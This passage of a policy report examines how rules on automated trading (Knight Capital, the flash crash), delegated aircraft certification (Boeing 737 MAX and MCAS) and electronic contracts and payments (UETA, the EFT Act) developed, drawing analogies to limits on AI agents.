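Smaller accidents were already common. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each, which cost the firm at least $225 million. In September 2008 erroneous orders from a single firm briefly cut Google's share price by 93 per cent. Nasdaq alone granted about 4,000 requests to cancel mistaken trades that year.

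### A rule proposed before the flash crash

The exchanges had told brokers for years to control these risks, but the SEC described the guidance from the New York Stock Exchange and the brokers' own regulatory body as mainly advisory. Nasdaq wrote a binding rule, which the SEC approved in January 2010, but Nasdaq then delayed it for almost a year. The SEC wanted one rule for all exchanges so that traders couldn't move to the most lenient exchange.

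| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2010 | The SEC publishes its proposed market access rule |
| 6 May 2010 | The flash crash |
| 10 June 2010 | The SEC approves trading pauses for individual large stocks |
| November 2010 | The SEC adopts the market access rule |
| 14 July 2011 | Most of the rule takes effect |
| 30 November 2011 | Brokers must also enforce credit and capital limits |
| 1 August 2012 | Knight Capital's software sends millions of unintended orders |
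| 8 April 2013 | Price bands for individual stocks begin |
| 16 October 2013 | The SEC announces its order against Knight |

The market access rule, officially Rule 15c3-5, requires a broker's systems to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. With narrow exceptions, the broker has to control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's promise. It must review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

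The flash crash came while the SEC was still considering comments on the proposal. Rooney (2010) reports in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* that federal regulators traced it to a large investor's automated selling of E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to Chilton (2010) in *Crash Cart*, the program sold 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. Chilton, then a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, stressed that there was no single culprit. Investors were already nervous about European debt, and buyers were becoming scarce.

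The program had a poor limit. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the first contracts and resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, and it finished selling in about 20 minutes. US markets fell more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered. Some shares traded more than 60 per cent below their earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

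The market access rule would probably not have prevented the flash crash. The investor meant to sell, and the regulators did not report that the sale broke a credit limit. A minimum price in the program's instructions would have helped more. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the release that adopted the rule, uses the crash mainly as an example of how fast prices can move. The SEC had received 47 comment letters, nearly all in favour of the rule's aim, and made only narrow changes to the proposal. The crash may have made the rule easier to adopt, but the SEC had written most of it before the crash.

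Two weeks before brokers had to comply, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) gave them until 30 November 2011 to meet some of the requirements. The delay covered the credit and capital limits for all securities, according to the law firm Cadwalader's client note, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

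The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, called SMARS, took a customer's order (the parent order) and split it into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges. If the parent order is for Q shares and the child orders have so far bought q₁, q₂ and so on, the router should never let the total exceed the parent:

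q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ Q

As with the budgets of several sub-agents, some part of the system has to keep count.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which originally had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if activated.

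In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, staff copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

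At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails to a group of staff that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the defective code turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

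Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened. Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code then started running on those servers too. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### The limits that would have stopped the orders

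A check for duplicate orders, which the rule required, would have prevented nearly all of the loss if Knight had placed it between the router and the exchanges. If a customer wants 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, the check compares the orders sent to the exchanges with the customer's parent order and blocks the next child order. One part of Knight's systems had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

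The required limit on the firm's total capital at risk would have worked more slowly but would still have prevented most of Knight's losses. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second. An automatic limit of $200 million, which is generous for a fault that began with 212 small orders, would have stopped trading after about 80 seconds. If losses rose in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

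Knight had controls, but most were in the wrong place or couldn't block orders. It checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router. A cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market price did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 did. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop orders.

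Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. When trading was heavy, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Knight was able to build an automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups already had one for some strategies.

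Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that this was enough to comply. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

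The chief executive's certificate didn't help either. Because of a drafting error he didn't notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and all believed the firm complied.

The rule therefore followed failure only in part. It came after years of smaller errors, and after naked access had become common. But the SEC proposed it before the flash crash, and every part of it relevant to Knight had been binding for at least eight months when Knight failed. The technology was also available. The missing step at Knight was testing whether the required limits would stop a bad order.

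After its trading error, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the error cost, so the prospect of a similar loss was probably a stronger reason for other brokers to check their systems.

### Rules that came later

The clearest case of a rule prompted by failure is the limit on sudden price moves in individual stocks. On 18 May 2010, staff at the two regulators published preliminary findings on the flash crash, and they published a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. By 10 June, before the full report came out, the exchanges had approval to pause trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved too sharply. They extended the pauses to nearly all other stocks over the following year.

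Price bands then replaced these pauses. The SEC's approval order, in the Federal Register (2012), explains how they work. Computers calculate R, a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, a large company's stock priced above $3 can trade only within 5 per cent of R:

0.95R ≤ price ≤ 1.05R

If a stock's average price is $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42, a band of 5 per cent either side. The band is 10 per cent for smaller companies' stocks. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, which gives people time to work out whether the price has moved for a good reason.

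The bands protect the market better than they protect a firm from its own software. A program that slightly overpays for shares thousands of times can ruin its owner without moving any price by 5 per cent, so Knight would still have needed its own limits.

The SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, known as Regulation SCI, in November 2014, after a series of technical failures at exchanges. It covers exchanges, clearing houses and some large private trading venues, which must test their systems, notify the SEC immediately of significant failures and send a written report within 24 hours. These mandatory rules replaced a voluntary programme that dated from 1989. However, Regulation SCI does not cover an ordinary broker's order router, which is what failed at Knight. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend the regulation to the largest brokers but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

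European supervisors issued guidelines on automated trading in early 2012, a few months before Knight's failure. Binding EU rules followed in January 2018, a year later than planned because regulators and firms needed more time to build the systems. The rules require each firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

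Knight's experience shows why a kill switch needs that second requirement. The account that filled up on 1 August held positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. A firm must then either stop all its trading, including the part that is working properly, or let the fault continue. Even a prompt stop cancels only unfilled orders, so the firm keeps whatever it has already bought.

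The CFTC began consulting on automated trading in futures markets in 2013 and proposed detailed rules, called Regulation Automated Trading, in November 2015. The proposal would have required trading firms, the brokers that handle their trades, and the exchanges to each have pre-trade limits and a way to cancel orders. Many automated traders would have had to register, and the CFTC could have inspected their source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly to the inspections because the code contains their trading strategies. A revised version in 2016 didn't end the dispute, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020.

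In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three short principles instead of a detailed rule. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC. These principles should remain suitable for longer than a detailed rule would, and they kept the central idea that software must check an order before it trades. But they let each exchange decide which controls are reasonable, and Knight's review shows how easily an organisation can find its own controls satisfactory. The CFTC might have obtained more specific limits, and sooner, if it had not tied them to the dispute over source code.

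### Did the controls work, and were they worth the cost?

The best evidence concerns price bands, because every trade leaves a public price. In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (2017), the SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang studied large price moves that quickly reversed, as those in the flash crash did. They found that such reversals were less frequent under the bands than before individual stocks had any limits, and found some evidence that the bands worked better than the earlier pauses. Comparing different periods can't fully separate the effect of a rule from that of calmer markets, but the result is consistent with the bands working.

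The bands also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 prices fell sharply at the opening, and many securities stopped trading, reopened at poor prices and stopped again. The exchanges changed their reopening procedures in 2017 so that trading could resume only after an auction on the stock's main exchange. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent. They had started as a one-year pilot, which was extended six times and ran for six years. The exchanges had reported fewer cancelled trades under the bands. Running a binding limit as a pilot let the SEC and the exchanges find and correct its faults while investors already had some protection.

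Separate circuit breakers halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls too far in a day. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that studied these breakers, concluded that they worked as intended in March 2020 and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The group was assessing a system its own industry runs, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts.

The benefits of the market access rule are harder to measure. The rule did ban naked access, which was a large change if the 2009 estimates were even roughly right. But a blocked order never reaches the market, so the public sees only the failures.

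Some of the failures involved limits that were far too loose. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over control failures that had disrupted the market at least 15 times. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill had set its limit at 5 million shares per order. A limit that high blocks almost nothing, but it lets the firm report that it has a control.

Brokers also objected to the cost. The SEC estimated that the average broker would spend $16,000 on new hardware and software and $20,500 a year to maintain them, which made maintenance about $28 million a year for all 1,375 brokers. These estimates left out staff time. One firm replied that outside maintenance alone would cost over $1 million a year, and another said suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year. The SEC answered that its figures were averages and that most brokers already complied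 or nearly did. Other critics argued that the checks would slow trading and reduce the number of willing buyers and sellers, or that a rule aimed at naked access shouldn't cover a broker's ordinary business.

By the SEC's figures, Knight's loss alone would have paid for 16 years of maintenance across the whole industry. If every broker had to spend $2 million a year, the annual total would be $2.75 billion, and Knight's loss would have covered only two months. The true cost must lie between the SEC's estimate and $2.75 billion, since small brokers with simple businesses need much less than large ones. But the SEC's estimate was probably too low, because it assumed that most brokers needed only minor changes, as Knight had assumed about itself. Knight's failure had nothing to do with naked access, so the objection to covering a broker's ordinary business now looks much weaker.

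A more recent accident at Citigroup shows why hard limits matter. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader was able to dismiss the warnings about the remaining $189 billion, which went to a trading algorithm that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 and found that it had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

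## What happened when aircraft certification was delegated to manufacturers?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's own employees decide, on its behalf, whether much of a new aircraft meets the safety rules. The Boeing 737 MAX involved a second delegation, from the pilots to flight software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without their command. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, while the FAA was handing most of the checking to Boeing. Two 737 MAX crashes then killed 346 people.

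| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2016 | Boeing approves a more powerful version of MCAS |
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the 737 MAX |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people |
| 11 December 2018 | An FAA board reviews an estimate of further crashes |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |
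| November 2020 | The FAA lets the aircraft fly again |
| 27 December 2020 | The reform act becomes law |
| 5 January 2024 | A panel blows off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing regains the power to certify all finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. The FAA delegates because it has too few people to check everything and because a manufacturer's engineers know their own product best. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

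The current programme, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. It was meant to cover well-understood or low-risk designs, leaving the FAA to examine anything novel or critical to safety. The FAA also remained responsible for determining whether the whole aircraft complied with the rules.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new programme let Boeing appoint about 1,500 representatives itself and put Boeing managers between them and the FAA's experts. This spared the FAA a lot of queries, but a worried engineer usually had to convince Boeing before the FAA heard about the problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. Outside auditors hired by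 AI companies could face a similar conflict of interest.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, or one for every 60 or so representatives, and these engineers also had their own certification work. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. It also delegated key documents on MCAS. Delegating so many plans might have been safe if the FAA had kept everything novel, including MCAS, under its own review.

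### How MCAS gained power

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was very high. A sensor near the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. If this angle was too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

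In the original design, MCAS could act only at high speeds and in conditions that airline passengers would rarely experience. It needed high readings for both the angle and the G-force (the load on the aircraft in a sharp manoeuvre), and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the G-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS.

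The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation. If the pilots brought the nose back up and the sensor was still wrong, MCAS would push the nose down again. Our shop would have the same problem if it limited each order to £500 but set no monthly total.

Boeing already knew how to set tighter limits, because it had built another version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's power over the stabiliser among the safety issues that Boeing had to fix. The redesigned software resembles the tanker's:

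| Limit | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX as first certified | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle sensors used | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | Once | Repeated | Once per event |
| How pilots could overcome it | Pull back on the controls | Counter each movement, or cut power to the stabiliser motor | Pull back on the controls |

Boeing analysed single and multiple failures of MCAS before the 2016 change that made the system more powerful. It did not repeat the analysis afterwards, and its table of hazards still showed the old limits. In November 2012, one of its pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and he found the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal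 documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA.

The delegated staff noticed some of the danger. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also served as an FAA representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, the same engineer raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues concluded that pilots could cope, and nobody passed the concerns to the FAA because no rule required it.

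### What the regulator knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing says it told the agency many times that the software's operating range had grown, and FAA staff saw the new version during flight tests. But an international panel of aviation authorities, quoted by the House Transportation Committee, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents. Information about MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments. The agency wrote or received 88 papers on certification issues for the 737 MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

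Boeing had commercial reasons to play down the software. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the new one without simulator training. In June 2013 its staff wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might increase "certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing approved this plan. Boeing replies that it repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and called it new, and the committee accepts that it did so in some documents.

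On the morning Boeing approved the more powerful version of MCAS, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

The FAA had originally kept the right to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the final approval to Boeing. A month later it rejected the other, which needed corrections, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. A bank's risk committee would make the same mistake if it sent back a flawed report on a refund agent and told the product team to approve the next draft.

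The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had increased MCAS's power deliberately, but for the FAA officials who never reassessed it and the pilots who had never heard of it, the increase was closer to the authority creep that can occur when firms loosen an AI agent's limits.

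### Between the two crashes

The pilots could take back control by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

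The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off. Indonesia's investigators found that reliance on one sensor had left the flight controls vulnerable to a single failure. They also noted that pilots who did not know about MCAS could mistake it for a slower system they did know.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information.

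The FAA then estimated how many more crashes to expect if nobody fixed MCAS. It assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. Even so, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019.

This decision looks less reckless if we consider only the months until the fix. There were 387 aircraft in service by March 2019. If all 4,800 aircraft in the forecast flew for the full 30 years, the expected number of crashes for a fleet of 387 over seven months would be about

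15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) × 387 × 7/12 ≈ 0.024

or roughly a 2 per cent chance of one crash. The real forecast may have implied a somewhat higher risk, because airlines would receive the aircraft gradually and fly many of them for fewer years within that period. A 2 per cent chance of killing everyone on an airliner is still high for a known defect.

The estimate also depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half the crews failed to respond correctly, the same calculation would give more than one expected crash before July. By December, investigators knew of two airline crews who had faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had recovered with a third pilot's help. The FAA could reasonably expect its directive to help more crews respond correctly, but it had little evidence that 99 in 100 would. The agency also didn't know about the 2012 simulator test.

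Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, after another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times. The FAA was the last civil aviation authority to ground the aircraft. A later government review, reported by Airliner Watch (2023), found that the agency had received preliminary flight data on 11 March but struggled to compare it with the more detailed Lion Air data. Waiting for better data was harder to justify because the FAA already knew about a defect that could cause such a crash.

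### Was delegation to blame?

The FAA defended its system mainly by citing its safety record. Two months before the Lion Air crash, it announced that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. Delegation expanded over much of the same period, so it did not prevent a large improvement in safety.

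But these figures are weak evidence about how well the FAA was certifying new aircraft. They cover only US airlines, so they exclude the 346 people who died on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights in aircraft the FAA had certified. Airliners also stay in service for decades, and most of those flying in the 2010s had designs that the FAA approved before it fully introduced the new programme in 2009. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control may also have contributed to the decline.

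Regulators grounded two Boeing models developed under the new programme, the 787 and the 737 MAX. The FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery fires. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA's review had not caught the omission. Two models are a small sample, and the committee examined only Boeing's use of the programme. It did not blame delegation for every problem with either aircraft.

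The evidence that oversight had weakened is better. The inspector general warned in November 2011 that the FAA had not trained its engineers properly for their new role. In 2015 the inspector general found that many of the FAA's checks on delegated work picked up minor issues such as paperwork errors. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017, a month before the 737 MAX's certification, that audits after approval were unlikely to catch unsafe features.

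Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the House committee called the committee's report "partisan". But the international panel and the inspector general reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended the wider process, reporting that certifying the 737 MAX as a new aircraft rather than a version of an old one would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

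The Department of Transportation OIG also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Boeing found no violations in its own review after the Lion Air crash, though it acknowledged that it had not repeated the failure analysis. These findings reflect worse on the system than evidence of rule-breaking would have, because better compliance alone would not have prevented the crashes.

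Delegation was dangerous because the FAA no longer knew enough to decide what it could safely delegate. Ending delegation altogether would have been impractical, because to replace Boeing's representatives one for one, the FAA would have needed about 60 times as many engineers as it had in its Boeing office.

### What Congress changed

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate. A law of 5 October 2018 required the agency to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved manual, unless the agency found a safety reason to limit them. The Lion Air crash came 24 days later. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 removed that requirement, according to legislative notes published by CustomsMobile.

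The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act kept the delegation programme but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it inside a manufacturer. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the act also created penalties for interfering with those people, protected whistleblowers, ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and authorised more than $75 million for FAA technical staff. Manufacturers must also adopt formal systems for managing safety risks.

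The act also limits what the FAA may delegate. For critical features of large aircraft, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it can delegate the rest of the review. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* describes this conditional limit as a ban on delegating the review of key safety features. Checking the assumptions first targets the right weakness, since Boeing's case for MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would react. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew.

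These changes came 26 months after the first crash and more than nine years after the inspector general's first warning, too late to govern the aircraft's return to service. The grounding lasted 20 months (Shepardson, 2021) and ended about a month before the act became law. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that, during the recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA was therefore still having trouble getting independent evidence on the most important assumption, which was how pilots would react.

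The independent review found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to reduce opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through decisions about pay and layoffs. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 report, but the inspector general still lists two as open. One of the two is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to the 737.

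### Withdrawing Boeing's powers and returning them

The FAA also took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual finished aircraft, which is separate from approving designs and which it had delegated to Boeing. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The flaw in MCAS was in the design, so closer inspection of finished aircraft would not have caught it.

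The FAA had been certifying every new 737 MAX itself for more than four years when, in January 2024, a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed the plug during a repair and that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. By the final inspection, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been.

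The FAA responded by capping production at 38 of these aircraft a month, a limit it could enforce by counting them. It gradually raised the cap to 47 by summer 2026.

In September 2025 the FAA began to return Boeing's power to certify finished aircraft. FAA inspectors and Boeing staff certified aircraft in alternating weeks, and Funk reports that the two groups' findings were similar. *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX* (Corry, 2026) reports that Boeing regained the power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that government inspectors would stay in the factories and could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

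That is a sensible use of their time, since the missing bolts would have been easier to find before the cabin wall went on. Trying out the delegation before fully restoring it was also clearly better than how the FAA had handed over the MCAS documents. However, Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may become less careful now that the comparison has ended. The FAA could guard against this by re-inspecting randomly chosen finished aircraft, without telling Boeing in advance which ones.

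## Has any field written its rules before the systems were in use?

Regulators of securities trading and aircraft certification made many of their most important changes after something had gone badly wrong. Some lawmakers have acted sooner. Congress limited consumers' losses from electronic payments in 1978, US states recognised contracts made by software in 1999, and Britain passed a law on self-driving vehicles in 2024, before it had a commercial driverless service. How well these rules worked depended on whether people could use them in time and whether they suited the technology that arrived.

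### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

In the 1990s, a business that traded by computer could not be sure that a court would enforce its contracts. Many laws required paper, and it was unclear whether two machines could make an agreement that no human had read. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for US states to adopt, formed a committee on the problem in 1997 (Gabriel, 2000, *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*). Two years later, the Conference approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

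UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic messages, without a person's review. Two such agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing. The intention that contract law requires comes from people's decision to program and use the machines. The drafters give an example much like our shop's ordering agent, in which a computer sends a purchase order when it receives certain stock figures. The order counts as the act of the person whose computer sent it.

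Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. It bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", as quoted in *Validity and Consumer Consent*.

UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could do only what its programming allowed, but they thought AI might later enable agents "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

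The harder question is what happens when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose a café owner in Ohio wants ten boxes of cups but accidentally types 100 on a supplier's website. If the site gives her no chance to correct the order, UETA lets her cancel it, provided she promptly reports the error, takes reasonable steps to return the cups, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The supplier can't remove this right in its contract, so it has a good reason to add a confirmation page.

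Suppose her AI agent misreads the listing and orders ten pallets for $4,800. The right to cancel covers only errors that a human makes when dealing with the other side's machine. The drafters' official comment treats an electronic agent's mistake as a system error, which usually falls under the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, the owner may escape the contract if the supplier had reason to know about the error. She has a decent argument if she has bought ten boxes every month for years, but a weak one if this is her first order.

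Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads the right to cancel more broadly, as letting customers reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The official comment doesn't support that reading, though it might be a good rule for AI agents. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* also asks how obvious a mistake must be before the other side should notice it. In its example, an agent books a hotel in France and leaves a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

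A less familiar part of UETA could help the café more. It applies when two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. That party can cancel a mistaken order if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure. The official comment applies this to machine errors as well as human ones. The café and the supplier could agree that the supplier will check each order against the limit in the agent's token. If the supplier then accepted a $4,800 order on a token with a $280 limit, the owner would have a good case for cancelling it.

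UETA was therefore in place long before AI agents were in use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the act applies to AI shopping agents, including when they make errors. The act works well for forming contracts but poorly for dealing with mistakes of judgement. It also does little to bound delegation, because its main effect is to hold people to the contracts their machines make.

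The law was also less far ahead of practice than it looks from 2026. When it was drafted, car manufacturers' computers were already ordering parts from suppliers' computers, and the drafters used this as an example. They could study automated trade that already worked, and trade by AI agents later took much the same form.

### A cap on losses from electronic payments

Electronic payment was new but already in use when Congress regulated it. Banks installed an average of 1,200 cash machines a year from 1974 to 1976, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Selected Electronic Funds Transfer Issues* (1982). By 1981 there were about 25,000, so most of the early growth came while Congress was writing the law or afterward.

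Congress created a National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers on 28 October 1974, with 26 members drawn partly from the agencies that regulated banks and communications (U.S. Code (2011)). It did not meet until February 1976. In *Checks and Balances*, Vidan (2020) describes members who were unsure whether their job was to set standards, assess existing systems or protect consumers, and who spent a two-day workshop trying to define electronic fund transfers.

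While the commission was getting started, Senator William Proxmire proposed a moratorium on the new systems, arguing that the commission should finish its study before banks made changes that would be hard to reverse. Opponents replied that the commission would have nothing to study if banks stopped experimenting. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard professor, added that the bill's definition would cover almost any machine that used electronic impulses, including the telephone. The bill died in committee.

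Oettinger's objection was fair, since a ban needs a clearer boundary than a rule on who bears a loss. The commission reported in October 1977, and a year later Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The act's limits on consumers' losses took effect in February 1979, more than a year before most of its other provisions.

Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions*, explains how the limits work when someone loses a bank card. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss can lose at most $50. If she takes longer, but reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first theft, the most she can lose is

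min($500, min($50, A) + B)

where A is the amount stolen up to the end of those two days, and B is the amount stolen afterwards that prompt notice would have prevented. If a thief takes $600 early and $100 late, she loses $150. If the thief takes $100 early and $600 late, she loses the full $500. The formula gives her a strong reason to report quickly. If she reports within the two days, the bank bears everything above $50, so it has a reason to prevent theft.

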